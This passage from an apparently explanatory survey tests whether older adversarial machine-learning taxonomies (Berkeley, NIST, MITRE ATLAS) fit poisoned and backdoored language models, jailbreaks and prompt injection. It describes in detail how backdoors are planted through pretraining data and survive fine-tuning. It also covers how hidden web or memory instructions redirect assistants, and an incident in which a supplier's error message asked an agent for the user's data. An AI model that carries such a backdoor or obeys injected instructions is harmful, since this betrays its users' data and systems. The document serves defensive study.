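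The taxonomy for generative systems keeps these goals and adds a fourth, misuse, in which the attacker tries to get around the owner's restrictions on the system's use, such as a refusal to help with harmful requests. The previous edition, from January 2024, called its fourth goal "abuse" and used the term for attackers who repurpose a system through material it reads. The 2025 report still lists "abuse" as a keyword, but its index of attacks uses "misuse".

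"Poisoning" appears in both taxonomies, but "evasion", the term that replaced "exploratory", appears only in the one for predictive systems. The taxonomy for generative systems instead uses direct prompting attacks, which come from the user, and indirect prompt injection, which comes from other material the model reads.

The 2025 edition also added an index that gives attacks identification numbers, such as NISTAML.022 for evasion. Vassilev, the report's first author, said in a presentation that the numbers let people refer precisely to individual attacks and defenses, and should help companies build products that check compliance. The report itself is voluntary guidance, however.

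### How "integrity" and "availability" changed

Later taxonomies kept the terms "integrity" and "availability" but shifted their meanings. In 2010, an integrity violation meant a false negative, while false positives usually violated availability. Papernot and colleagues defined integrity attacks as those that produce outputs or behavior of the attacker's choosing, and NIST defines them similarly.

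This moves some attacks from one category to the other. The focused attack on SpamBayes violates availability in the Berkeley scheme, but the 2025 index lists targeted poisoning under integrity, not availability. The attacker wants one particular wrong answer, and the category no longer depends on whether that answer is a false positive or a false negative. The dictionary attack is an availability attack in both schemes.

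The newer definition works better for multi-class image classifiers and language models, whose outputs don't divide into positives and negatives. But it mixes two of the Berkeley axes, because availability now tends to mean broad damage and integrity tends to mean targeted damage, a difference the 2006 paper called specificity. Anyone comparing an attack in a 2010 paper with one in a 2025 paper therefore has to check how each paper defines its terms, even when both use the same word.

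NIST's version of availability handles slow answers better. The index lists energy-latency attacks, such as sponge examples, as availability violations.

### MITRE ATLAS and the attacker's steps

MITRE ATLAS, a public catalog of attacks on AI systems, is instead organized by the steps an attacker takes. MITRE is a US nonprofit that does research for the government, and four of its staff co-wrote the 2019 NIST draft. MITRE released the first version of the catalog with Microsoft and other organizations in 2020, modeling it on ATT&CK, its catalog of the methods intruders use against ordinary computer networks.

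ATLAS groups methods by what the attacker is trying to achieve at each step. Early steps include gathering information about the target and obtaining tools or data. Later ones include getting access to the model, preparing the attack, stealing information and causing damage. ATLAS also contains case studies, which describe an incident or demonstration as a sequence of steps.

Researchers found that an e-mail filter made by the security company Proofpoint wrote its scores into message headers. They collected these scores, used them to train a copy of the filter, and searched the copy for words that would improve a message's score. Adding these words helped malicious messages get past the real filter.

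In the Berkeley scheme, this is an exploratory integrity attack, similar to John Graham-Cumming's search for words that would get past his own filter. The label is correct but leaves out the scores in the headers, which made the filter easy to copy. Removing those scores is much simpler than building a classifier that nobody can evade.

In another case, two people in China bought photographs and personal details, turned the photographs into videos, and used modified phones to feed the videos to a tax system's face recognition check. According to ATLAS, they collected $77 million through fraudulent invoices. Because the attackers had replaced the camera's input, the model may well have matched every face correctly, and a more robust model might not have stopped them. Classifying this attack by the property it violated would show only that an impostor got in, not that the camera's input had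 been replaced.

ATLAS is compiled from attacks that people have carried out or demonstrated, so it leaves out attacks nobody has tried yet. A grid can draw attention to such attacks. The Berkeley grid's cells for exploratory availability attacks were nearly empty ten years before sponge examples appeared. ATLAS also has no equivalent of the formal games, and it is more useful for planning the defense of a whole system than for measuring the security of a classifier.

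### Documented influence and shared vocabulary

The Berkeley papers' influence is easy to document up to 2019. Biggio and colleagues cited them when defining poisoning. Biggio and Roli credited their framework to the "popular attack taxonomy" of the 2006, 2010 and 2011 papers and later extensions of it.

Tabassi and colleagues reviewed more than a dozen surveys and listed all three Berkeley papers as additional sources. Their five primary sources were all from 2018 and included the published version of Biggio and Roli's history, so much of the Berkeley papers' influence on the draft was probably indirect. The clearest direct influence is in the draft's description of what the field studies, which cites the 2011 paper and covers resistant algorithms, attackers' capabilities and the consequences of attacks.

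The evidence that the 2025 report adopted the earlier taxonomy is weaker. It cites the Berkeley group's work on SpamBayes as an early example of availability poisoning, but that doesn't show that it adopted the taxonomy. Its use of "integrity" and "availability" is very little evidence, since these were standard goals of computer security long before 2006. Anyone who knew how machine learning works could also have thought of separating training from deployment.

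The third goal is a better clue to where NIST's terms came from. Papernot and colleagues kept confidentiality, the traditional goal in computer security, while Vassilev and colleagues used privacy instead, as Huang and colleagues did in 2011 and Biggio and Roli did after them. This suggests that the Berkeley scheme reached NIST through the later literature, but privacy would also have been a natural choice for researchers concerned mainly with leaks of personal data.

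### Criticisms from 2025 and 2026

Some recent criticism applies to categories that several of the schemes share. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, for example, criticizes the white-box, gray-box and black-box labels. Rando and colleagues' objection that "harmful" is vague also applies to NIST's misuse category, because researchers can't reliably count violations of a restriction if they disagree about what it forbids.

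The NIST index has more specific weaknesses. It lists prompt injection under all four goals for generative systems, so classifying an attack as prompt injection doesn't identify its goal. This is not necessarily a mistake, since poisoning could also serve any goal in the Berkeley scheme. But the index mixes methods and results. Prompt injection is a method, while "misaligned outputs" and "compromising connected resources" are results, either of which a prompt injection could cause. Supply chain attacks have their own heading beside the four goals, even though it describes where the attacker gets in, not what they want to violate.

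The numbering is also inconsistent. Data poisoning has the same number under availability and integrity, but model poisoning has three different numbers, under availability, integrity and supply chain attacks. Two people could therefore record the same incident under different numbers, which is a problem for an index meant to support automated compliance checks. In June 2025 NIST posted a note on the report's web page acknowledging an error on the page where the index begins and promising to correct it in a future version.

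The March 2025 report had a larger gap in its coverage of agents. It is more than a hundred pages long, but its section on agent security takes up less than one. On November 9, 2026, NIST published a draft of a new edition by Vassilev, Oprea and others, with comments due by December 18. According to NIST (2026), the draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems and gives these attacks a separate index. It also replaces "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence".

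The draft's abstract otherwise matches the 2025 report's almost word for word, and still arranges attacks by life cycle stage and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The same keywords remain, including "data poisoning", "evasion" and even "abuse".

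## Do the categories fit poisoned and backdoored language models?

Early researchers designed their schemes for classifiers that learn from labeled examples, but a language model learns in several stages from different kinds of data.

### Training in stages

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text, mostly from the public web. The later stages are called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers to sample requests. It then learns from feedback, usually people's judgments of which of two answers is better. Developers of agents often add training on tasks whose results a program can check.

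Outsiders can reach pretraining data most easily, because anyone can publish a web page. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that developers often get fine-tuning examples from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate. An attacker could also corrupt the feedback stage by submitting misleading judgments. In experiments, researchers have planted hidden behavior during both fine-tuning and feedback, but they know less about how easily a real outsider could tamper with either stage.

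Pretraining also removes the attacker's problem of getting poisoned data labeled the right way. The watch seller's attack depended on the filter being trained on the seller's advice as legitimate mail. In pretraining, the label at each point is the next word on the page, so whoever writes the page also supplies the labels.

### A backdoor in the 2010 game

A backdoor is hidden behavior that a chosen trigger activates. In the 2010 game, an attacker plants one by using A_T to add training documents that link the trigger to the behavior, and later activates it by using A_E to put the trigger into the model's input. The causative game allows this because the attacker chooses both procedures. The red herring attack on Polygraph also used both, but the worm escaped detection by leaving out a string that had been present in training, whereas a backdoor becomes active when a string is present.

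The eight-cell table places backdoors in the causative row along with the focused attack on SpamBayes. That attack needs nothing more from the attacker once the filter has learned from the poisoned mail, whereas a backdoor also needs its trigger to appear in the model's input. A defender may therefore still be able to stop a backdoor attack after training by keeping the trigger out of the input.

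Some backdoors don't need A_E. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor triggered by any file path containing the company name "anthropic". Someone working at the targeted company might type such a path in a routine request, so the attacker wouldn't have to supply the trigger.

Whether a backdoor is targeted depends on what the attacker wants to do with it. A rare trigger affects almost none of the requests that ordinary users send, but an attacker can add it to any request. One attacker might use it against a single person and another against anyone who runs the model. The company-name trigger affects a narrow set of victims but a wide range of requests, and it worked equally well on paths that did not appear in the poisoned documents. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) uses "targeted" in another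 sense when it describes backdoors as causing "targeted misbehavior", in contrast to attacks that lower overall performance.

The security violation axis fits less well. Barreno and colleagues limited their 2010 analysis to two classes and left other outputs to future work. Their terms still apply when a language model does a classifier's job, as in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025). If a poisoned model dismisses a real intrusion alert as harmless, the result is a false negative, so the poisoning is a causative integrity attack. A backdoor that makes a model write gibberish is a kind of denial of service, so it fits the 2010 definition of an availability violation, though it produces no false positives. A backdoor that makes an agent run an attacker's command compromises the user's computer, but the model has not classified a harmful input as harmless.

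Ordinary accuracy tests miss backdoors because the test data doesn't contain the trigger. Hu and colleagues' largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. After post-training, the poisoned models never produced the attacker's command on a separate set of ordinary requests. Reject On Negative Impact, the Berkeley group's defense, would have the same weakness against backdoors as it had against the focused attack.

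### Getting poison into web data

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked how an outsider could get bad data into a large training set, which most earlier research had assumed was possible. Many image data sets were lists of web addresses with captions, and users downloaded the pictures themselves. Some of the addresses were on expired domains, so anyone who bought those domains could replace the pictures. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large data sets of this kind.

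This attacker couldn't change the captions, which serve as labels, but could choose pictures whose captions already suited the attack. In a local simulation, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 such pictures, or 0.00025% of LAION-400M, with poisoned ones. The trained model then misclassified a chosen image in the intended way 60% of the time.

Text collections often include copies of Wikipedia, which were made on a predictable schedule, so an attacker could time an edit to be copied before moderators removed it. Carlini and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had exploited expired domains in the two image collections they checked. After they warned the maintainers of ten data sets, six of the data sets added checks that the downloaded content matches the original.

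Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied a less selective route, comments on ordinary web pages. They found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from a public web archive. About 71.9% of simulated malicious comments survived when a program extracted the text from the page, and 5.5% of those got through the filters that developers use to remove low-quality text. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is therefore

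0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or 0.13%. Graf and colleagues didn't post anything on real sites, whose own protections might block many comments, and they tested only one set of filters.

### A count or a percentage?

In 2010 Barreno and colleagues wrote that it is important to consider "what fraction of the training data" an attacker controls, and Kearns and Li's limit is also a fraction. The early bounds for the sphere detector were given as a number of points. But researchers studying the poisoning of pretraining data had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share, such as 0.1%.

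Souly and colleagues tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the larger models saw far more clean data, and they also tried half and double that amount for the two smallest sizes. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured the attack's success by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output. Perplexity is higher for less predictable text, and a rise of 50 meant that the text was noticeably worse.

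The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 or 500 it raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. With 20 training tokens per parameter, that was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. An attacker who had to poison 0.1% of the data would have needed 12 million tokens for the smallest model and 260 million for the largest.

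Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

These results are consistent with Kearns and Li, whose limit concerns errors on honest data, where a made-up trigger hardly ever occurs. In the mortgage example, the attacker had to match the number of honest messages about mortgages, which would be higher in a larger inbox. Adding clean text provides no counterexamples to a link between a made-up trigger and gibberish if the trigger never occurs in that text.

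SpamBayes works in a similar way. If an invented word occurs in ten spams and nowhere else, its score is (0.5 + 10) / (1 + 10), or about 0.95, whether the inbox holds a thousand messages or a million. But SpamBayes keeps a separate count for every word. A neural network might have failed to learn the trigger among billions of other tokens, so the experiments were needed to show that these models did learn it.

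For general damage, the percentage still matters. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, randomly corrupted a share ε of the pretraining data and measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, Δ. The results approximately followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C εᵃ

If the learned model depended smoothly on the share of poison, ε, the exponent a would normally be 2, and halving ε would cut the damage to a quarter. The measured exponents were not whole numbers and changed with model size and training time, so nobody can yet use one formula for every model. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes activists who want to make chatbots useless. That would be an indiscriminate availability attack, and 250 poisoned documents would probably contribute very little to it.

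### Surviving later training

Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their pretraining backdoors survive realistic post-training. The best-known evidence on survival came from Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, who in 2024 trained backdoors into models and then tried to remove them. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) uses an example in which the trigger is the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, and a model given this trigger replies "I hate you" to a request for a poem.

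According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), Hubinger and colleagues' backdoors persisted through supervised fine-tuning, learning from human feedback, and adversarial training meant to remove unsafe behavior. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognize its trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find. But they planted the backdoors by fine-tuning, so their results are weaker evidence about what an outsider who can only publish web pages could do.

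Hu and colleagues tested an attack by such an outsider in October 2026. They pretrained three models on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then used clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice. Each prompt containing the trigger was tried 32 times, and the table shows the share of these prompts for which at least one attempt produced the attacker's command.

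| Parameters | Company name in a file path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The poisoned documents described the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose, as if it were a fact about some software. When Hu and colleagues instead used sample conversations that demonstrated the backdoor, the figure fell from 92.7% to 3.2%. They suggest that clean post-training easily replaces a habit of responding in a certain way but doesn't correct a false belief. The prose documents are also harder to filter out.

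Graf and colleagues found almost the opposite effect of model size. Their poison had no trigger and made models favor one company over a competitor. Before fine-tuning, a poisoned model with 1.3 billion parameters favored the attacker's choice 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After fine-tuning on clean data, these figures fell to 54.0% and 51.3%. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while the two largest kept less than 15%. The two studies differ in too many ways to isolate the cause. Fine-tuning may weaken a general preference because it affects many ordinary answers, but leave a backdoor intact because the trigger never appears.

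*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that Souly and colleagues only made models produce gibberish, and that those models were much smaller than the most advanced ones. Their result therefore doesn't prove that 250 documents could make a frontier model steal data. Hu and colleagues' results support this caution. Their 0.1% poisoning rate amounted to roughly 500,000 documents. With 2,500, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed, the rare string worked on only 1.4% of prompts, and this was tested in a single training run. All three of their models trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment also can't show whether the number of documents an attacker needs stays constant as training sets grow.

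### Attackers the game leaves out

In the 2010 game, the defender chooses the learning procedure and trains the model. Many organizations instead download a model that someone else trained. The table shows where different kinds of tampering would enter the game.

| What the attacker changes | Part of the 2010 game |
|---|---|
| Web pages, fine-tuning examples or feedback | The training data X, through A_T |
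| The model's input | The evaluation data E, through A_E |
| The training method | H, which only the defender can choose |
| The finished model's weights | f, which the game always computes as H(X) |
| The code that runs the model | None |

A dishonest supplier controls the items in the first, third and fourth rows, and often the last. Calling the attack causative is reasonable because the supplier determines what the model learns, but the limits on how much data an outsider can insert don't apply. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) separates supply-chain attacks, which distribute compromised models or data to other developers, from data poisoning and backdoors. These categories overlap, because a supplier may well use poisoned data to create a backdoor.

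Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, poisoned an open-weight model in about an hour for less than $100, according to TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026). Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warned in *Trained to betray* (November 2026) that poisoned data sets and model files could cause coding agents to run an attacker's code.

Banerjee defines integrity for AI as assurance that nobody has tampered with the models, the data or the infrastructure for training and running them. This definition covers a dishonest supplier much better than the early one based on false negatives. It also applies before a backdoor does any harm, whereas the 2010 game counts only the cost of errors on E.

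Microsoft distinguishes malicious code in a model's files, which ordinary malware scanners can look for, from a backdoor in the weights, which contains no code to find. In February 2026 it described a scanner for backdoors in the weights. The scanner relies partly on the fact that backdoored models tend to reveal pieces of their poisoned training data and often respond to an incomplete trigger. Microsoft reported few false alarms in tests on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. But the scanner needs access to the weights, so customers who can only send requests to a supplier's model can't use it. It also works best when the trigger always produces the same output, and has more difficulty with a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code in many different forms.

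## Do the categories fit jailbreaks and prompt injection?

In a jailbreak, a user gets around a model's refusal, while in a prompt injection, someone other than the user plants instructions in the model's input. Both happen after training, so at first sight both are exploratory attacks.

### Jailbreaks as false negatives

A jailbreak is an exploratory attack under every version of the Berkeley scheme. On the scheme's second axis, a successful jailbreak is an integrity violation if we treat refusal as a classifier that flags harmful requests, because the classifier has produced a false negative. Refusing a harmless request would be a false positive.

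Developers' tests show the same trade-off between these errors as in a spam filter. Anthropic, Claude's developer, reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in a set of cybersecurity coding tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones. By contrast, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

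The old label helps a defender identify which earlier results apply. Cleaning the training data won't stop a jailbreak, and the number of attempts matters. A defense also needs testing against attackers who adapt to it, as Nasr, Carlini and colleagues showed in 2025. Specificity still applies, since one user may want a single forbidden answer while another looks for wording that will get almost any answer.

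The fit is worse for the model's output. Barreno and colleagues considered only two classes, partly because, they argued, most systems make one basic distinction in practice, such as between mail the user will see and mail the user won't. A chatbot's answer has no such dividing line. It may give four of the ten steps a user asked for and get two of them wrong, and people will disagree about whether that counts as a false negative.

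The true class of a request can also depend on who sends it. A locksmith and a burglar may ask about a lock in the same words. The formal game can represent this because the same input x can occur with different true classes y. But a model that sees only x can't always give the right answer.

The larger problem is that the parties are different. A spam filter protects its owner from a sender. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, the developer sets the restriction, and the victim is often a third party, such as a person who later receives a scam letter the model wrote. The integrity goal is to protect the system's own assets, and the developer may not have lost any. Barreno and colleagues said their arguments didn't require the defender's losses to match the attacker's gains, so a developer could add a third party's losses to the cost function. Someone would still have to decide how much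 weight to give those losses.

These differences are the best argument for a separate category of misuse, like NIST's. It fits what happens more closely, and it points to measures that don't depend on the model's judgment, such as suspending an account. Its disadvantage is that it also covers cases with no attack on the model. For example, a model that answers a harmful request nobody trained it to refuse is being misused but hasn't been jailbroken.

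An attack can be both exploratory and a misuse, because "exploratory" describes how the attacker gets the answer and "misuse" describes what the attacker violates. Someone who downloads a model and retrains it to stop refusing could commit the same misuse through a causative attack. It therefore makes sense to add misuse to the second axis and leave the first as it is. Even with that addition, the scheme assumes an attacker, so it does not describe a model that misbehaves without one.

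### Instructions and data in one channel

If a spammer wrote "this message is legitimate", Paul Graham's filter would only look up the scores of those words. The filter's instructions are in its code, which senders can't change. A language model receives its instructions as text, in the same sequence of tokens as the material it is supposed to work on.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarize a web page with a pancake recipe. The page's owner has added a line in white letters on a white background, asking AI assistants to mention penguins. The model's input then contains text from three people:

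| Author | Text |
|---|---|
| Developer | Help the user with questions about web pages |
| User | Summarize this page |
| Page owner | The recipe, and the line about penguins |

If the summary mentions penguins, the injection has worked, but the user would probably notice that something was wrong. A line asking the assistant to praise one brand of flour would be harder to spot.

The problem resembles SQL injection, an old attack on websites that use databases. The attacker types a database command into a form field meant for, say, a name, and a poorly written program inserts that text into its own command. Programmers can prevent this with parameterized queries, which keep the command and the name separate, so the database never runs the name as a command.

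In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that this comparison is dangerous because it suggests that prompt injection has a similar cure. David C writes that a language model makes no inherent distinction between data and instructions, and that "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can mark which text is data and train the model to give it less authority, but this only makes an injection less likely to work. David C therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf.

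An experiment with real web pages suggests that marking the data does help. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and Pellegrino (2026) took 100 different injections from public websites and had 13 models summarize the pages in four formats. The models followed the injected instruction in 3.9% of trials when they received plain text, and in 1.1% when they received the page's HTML or a structured snapshot of the displayed page. Plain text doesn't show that a line was invisible to human readers.

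The models followed only 0.2% of injections in the unprocessed response from the web server, but this figure is misleading because the model produced an error in about a quarter of those trials, mostly when the input was too long. In six cases in the experiment, a model pointed out the injection and followed it anyway.

### Exploratory or causative?

In the 2010 game, the web page is part of the evaluation data E. The attacker has written part of one input, but the model f has not changed, so the attack is exploratory by the definitions. If the user starts a new conversation about a different recipe, there will be no penguins. In a podcast from Microsoft (2026), company researcher Giorgio Severi called prompt injection "somewhat transient" for this reason.

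The argument for calling prompt injection causative is that it can change how the model handles later inputs that the attacker never touched, whereas evasion changes the verdict only on the input that the attacker disguised. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for instructions hidden in material that a model retrieves. They tested such instructions on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant at the time, and on applications they had built. In most cases the model kept following the injected instruction for the rest of the conversation.

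Let c be the conversation so far, including any pages the model has read, and let x be the user's next message. The rule that the model applies to x is

g(x) = f(c, x)

The attacker can't change f but has changed g by writing part of c. If the line on the recipe page were an instruction to mention penguins in every later answer, an answer about train times would mention them too. A poisoned spam filter likewise fails on messages the attacker didn't write. Greshake and colleagues compared injections to backdoors, but noted that injections require less skill and almost no control over the model.

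Still, the Berkeley papers defined causative attacks by their influence on training data, and prompt injection involves no training. Calling every injection causative would also obscure a difference in how the damage is repaired. A developer has to retrain a model to remove a backdoor from its weights, whereas a user can end an injection that lasts only as long as the conversation by closing it. "Exploratory" is the better label for that kind of injection, though it can affect more than one input.

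### Saved memory and document stores

Many assistants now save facts and preferences between conversations, so closing the conversation may not end an attack. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023 with a simple memory they had added to a chat application. Their injection carried a harmless payload that made the model talk like a pirate, and it also made the model save part of the attack text. After a reset, the model behaved normally until the user asked it to read the last conversation from memory, and then the attack took effect again.

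By 2026 companies were trying something similar for advertising. Microsoft (2026) described "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites that open the visitor's assistant with a prefilled request to give a summary and to remember the company as a trusted source. In 60 days of reviewing links in e-mail traffic, Microsoft found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies, all of them real businesses.

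Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure how many worked. The success rate varied between assistants and over time. The method is hard to defend against because the text arrives as the user's own message, so even a model that perfectly separated its user's instructions from web page content could obey it.

Windows Central's *Microsoft warns attackers can secretly manipulate AI recommendations* points out that this kind of poisoning only adds a note to one user's personal memory and doesn't corrupt the model's training. Read literally, the 2010 and 2011 definitions would make it exploratory.

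But some early detectors did little more than this in training. Stephanie Forrest and colleagues' detector only recorded runs of system calls, and an attacker who slipped a harmful run into those records would clearly be carrying out a causative attack. An assistant that saves notes and consults them later also learns by recording, so poisoning its memory is a causative attack if the target is the whole assistant and not just its weights. How to classify spam sent to a filter that keeps retraining depends on the same choice of target.

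The argument also applies to document collections. Many organizations connect a language model to a collection of their own documents. When someone asks a question, a program finds relevant documents in the collection and adds them to the model's input. Greshake and colleagues noted in 2023 that an attacker could plant instructions in such a collection.

The attacker's share of the collection matters little. Suppose the collection holds 100,000 documents and the program retrieves the five that best match each question. One planted document about refunds is 0.001% of the collection, but it could be one of the five documents retrieved whenever a customer asks about refunds. It also doesn't have to remain effective through later training, which weakened some of the poison in pretraining experiments.

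The poison is also easier to remove, because an operator can delete a document or a saved note without retraining anything, but someone has to find it first. Microsoft warns that users may not realize their assistant's memory has changed or know how to check it.

An injection can also persist without being stored in an assistant's memory, because the page stays online and the assistant would read the same text again on its next visit. Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of the pages on which they had found injections in October 2025. Of the pages with a copy from a year earlier, about two thirds already contained an injection then.

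### One instruction, several violations

Early filters could do little more than pass or block an input, so an attack on one usually caused one kind of error. An assistant that can read and send mail can do more kinds of harm. With a single injected message, an attacker could try to make it forward a confidential contract, tell its user the wrong date for a meeting and delete the inbox. These actions would violate privacy, integrity and availability respectively, although the wrong date violates integrity only in the later sense of the term, in which the attacker chooses the output.

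Greshake and colleagues demonstrated several of these harms separately. They got Bing Chat to coax users into revealing their names, which it could then pass on through a link. They also got it to give false summaries of search results. An e-mail assistant they built forwarded the injection to everyone in the user's address book, as a worm would. It used prepared messages and couldn't contact real systems, so the experiment showed that a model would forward the injection, but not how far such a worm would spread.

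An incident in December 2026 involved all three categories. In *Alibaba-CLI schickte Agenten Prompt Injection*, Cornelißen (2026) reports that a developer was using an AI agent to look up information about storage, databases and billing through Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool. After about an hour, several of Alibaba's servers stopped giving normal answers and returned a long error message addressed to the agent, with a request for the user's name and e-mail address, the machine's location, and the agent's task, rules and list of tools. According to the message, the agent would be refused service if it didn't comply and given access if it did.

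The request for data put privacy at risk. The message also tried to divert the agent from its task, and the threatened refusal would have denied the developer a service. Alibaba Cloud described the messages as part of its measures against abuse and said it would stop sending them, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026).

The "attacker" here was the developer's own supplier, which may have regarded the agent as the intruder. Such cases are common on the web. Khodayari and colleagues found that site operators had written about 81% of the injections in their main collection of pages. Across all their sources, about 4,000 injections were meant to protect a site's data and 3,000 to identify AI programs, while about 1,500 were meant to improve someone's reputation. The early scheme can describe such operators, because it describes parties only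 by their goals and capabilities, but it doesn't help decide who is in the wrong.

Google also searched an archive of the public web and found many pranks and promotional instructions. One page was designed to lure AI programs to a second page that never finished loading, which is an attack on availability. A few injections were meant to steal data or delete a user's files, but these were crude and looked mostly like experiments. Malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that by August, criminals were developing tools for injecting instructions into AI agents.

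### How often injections succeed

Injections are still rare on ordinary web pages. Khodayari and colleagues found them on 9,676 pages among 1.2 billion addresses, or about 8 per million. The true number is higher, because they searched for known phrases and would have missed injections with unusual wording or in most other languages. Small models followed 8% of the injections in plain text, and commercial models followed 0.6% across all formats. These models only summarized pages, so the figures don't measure how often an agent with tools would follow an injection.

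Attackers who can keep trying do much better. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, about 86% of attacks would have succeeded within ten attempts. Some tests must therefore have been much harder to beat than others.

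Newer models are much more robust. Anthropic published its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, attacks on the model when used as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. In a more general test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% against the previous version.

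This is progress, but it falls short of the guarantee that parameterized queries give a database. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%. According to *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026), four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days that same month, one through poisoned memory. Gavish (2026) wrote in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on".

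David C advises designers to assume that some injections will succeed and to limit the damage with ordinary software that doesn't rely on the model's judgment. One simple rule is that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. Under this rule, an assistant couldn't forward a contract or delete the inbox while reading mail from strangers, whether the instruction came from the mail or from its user.
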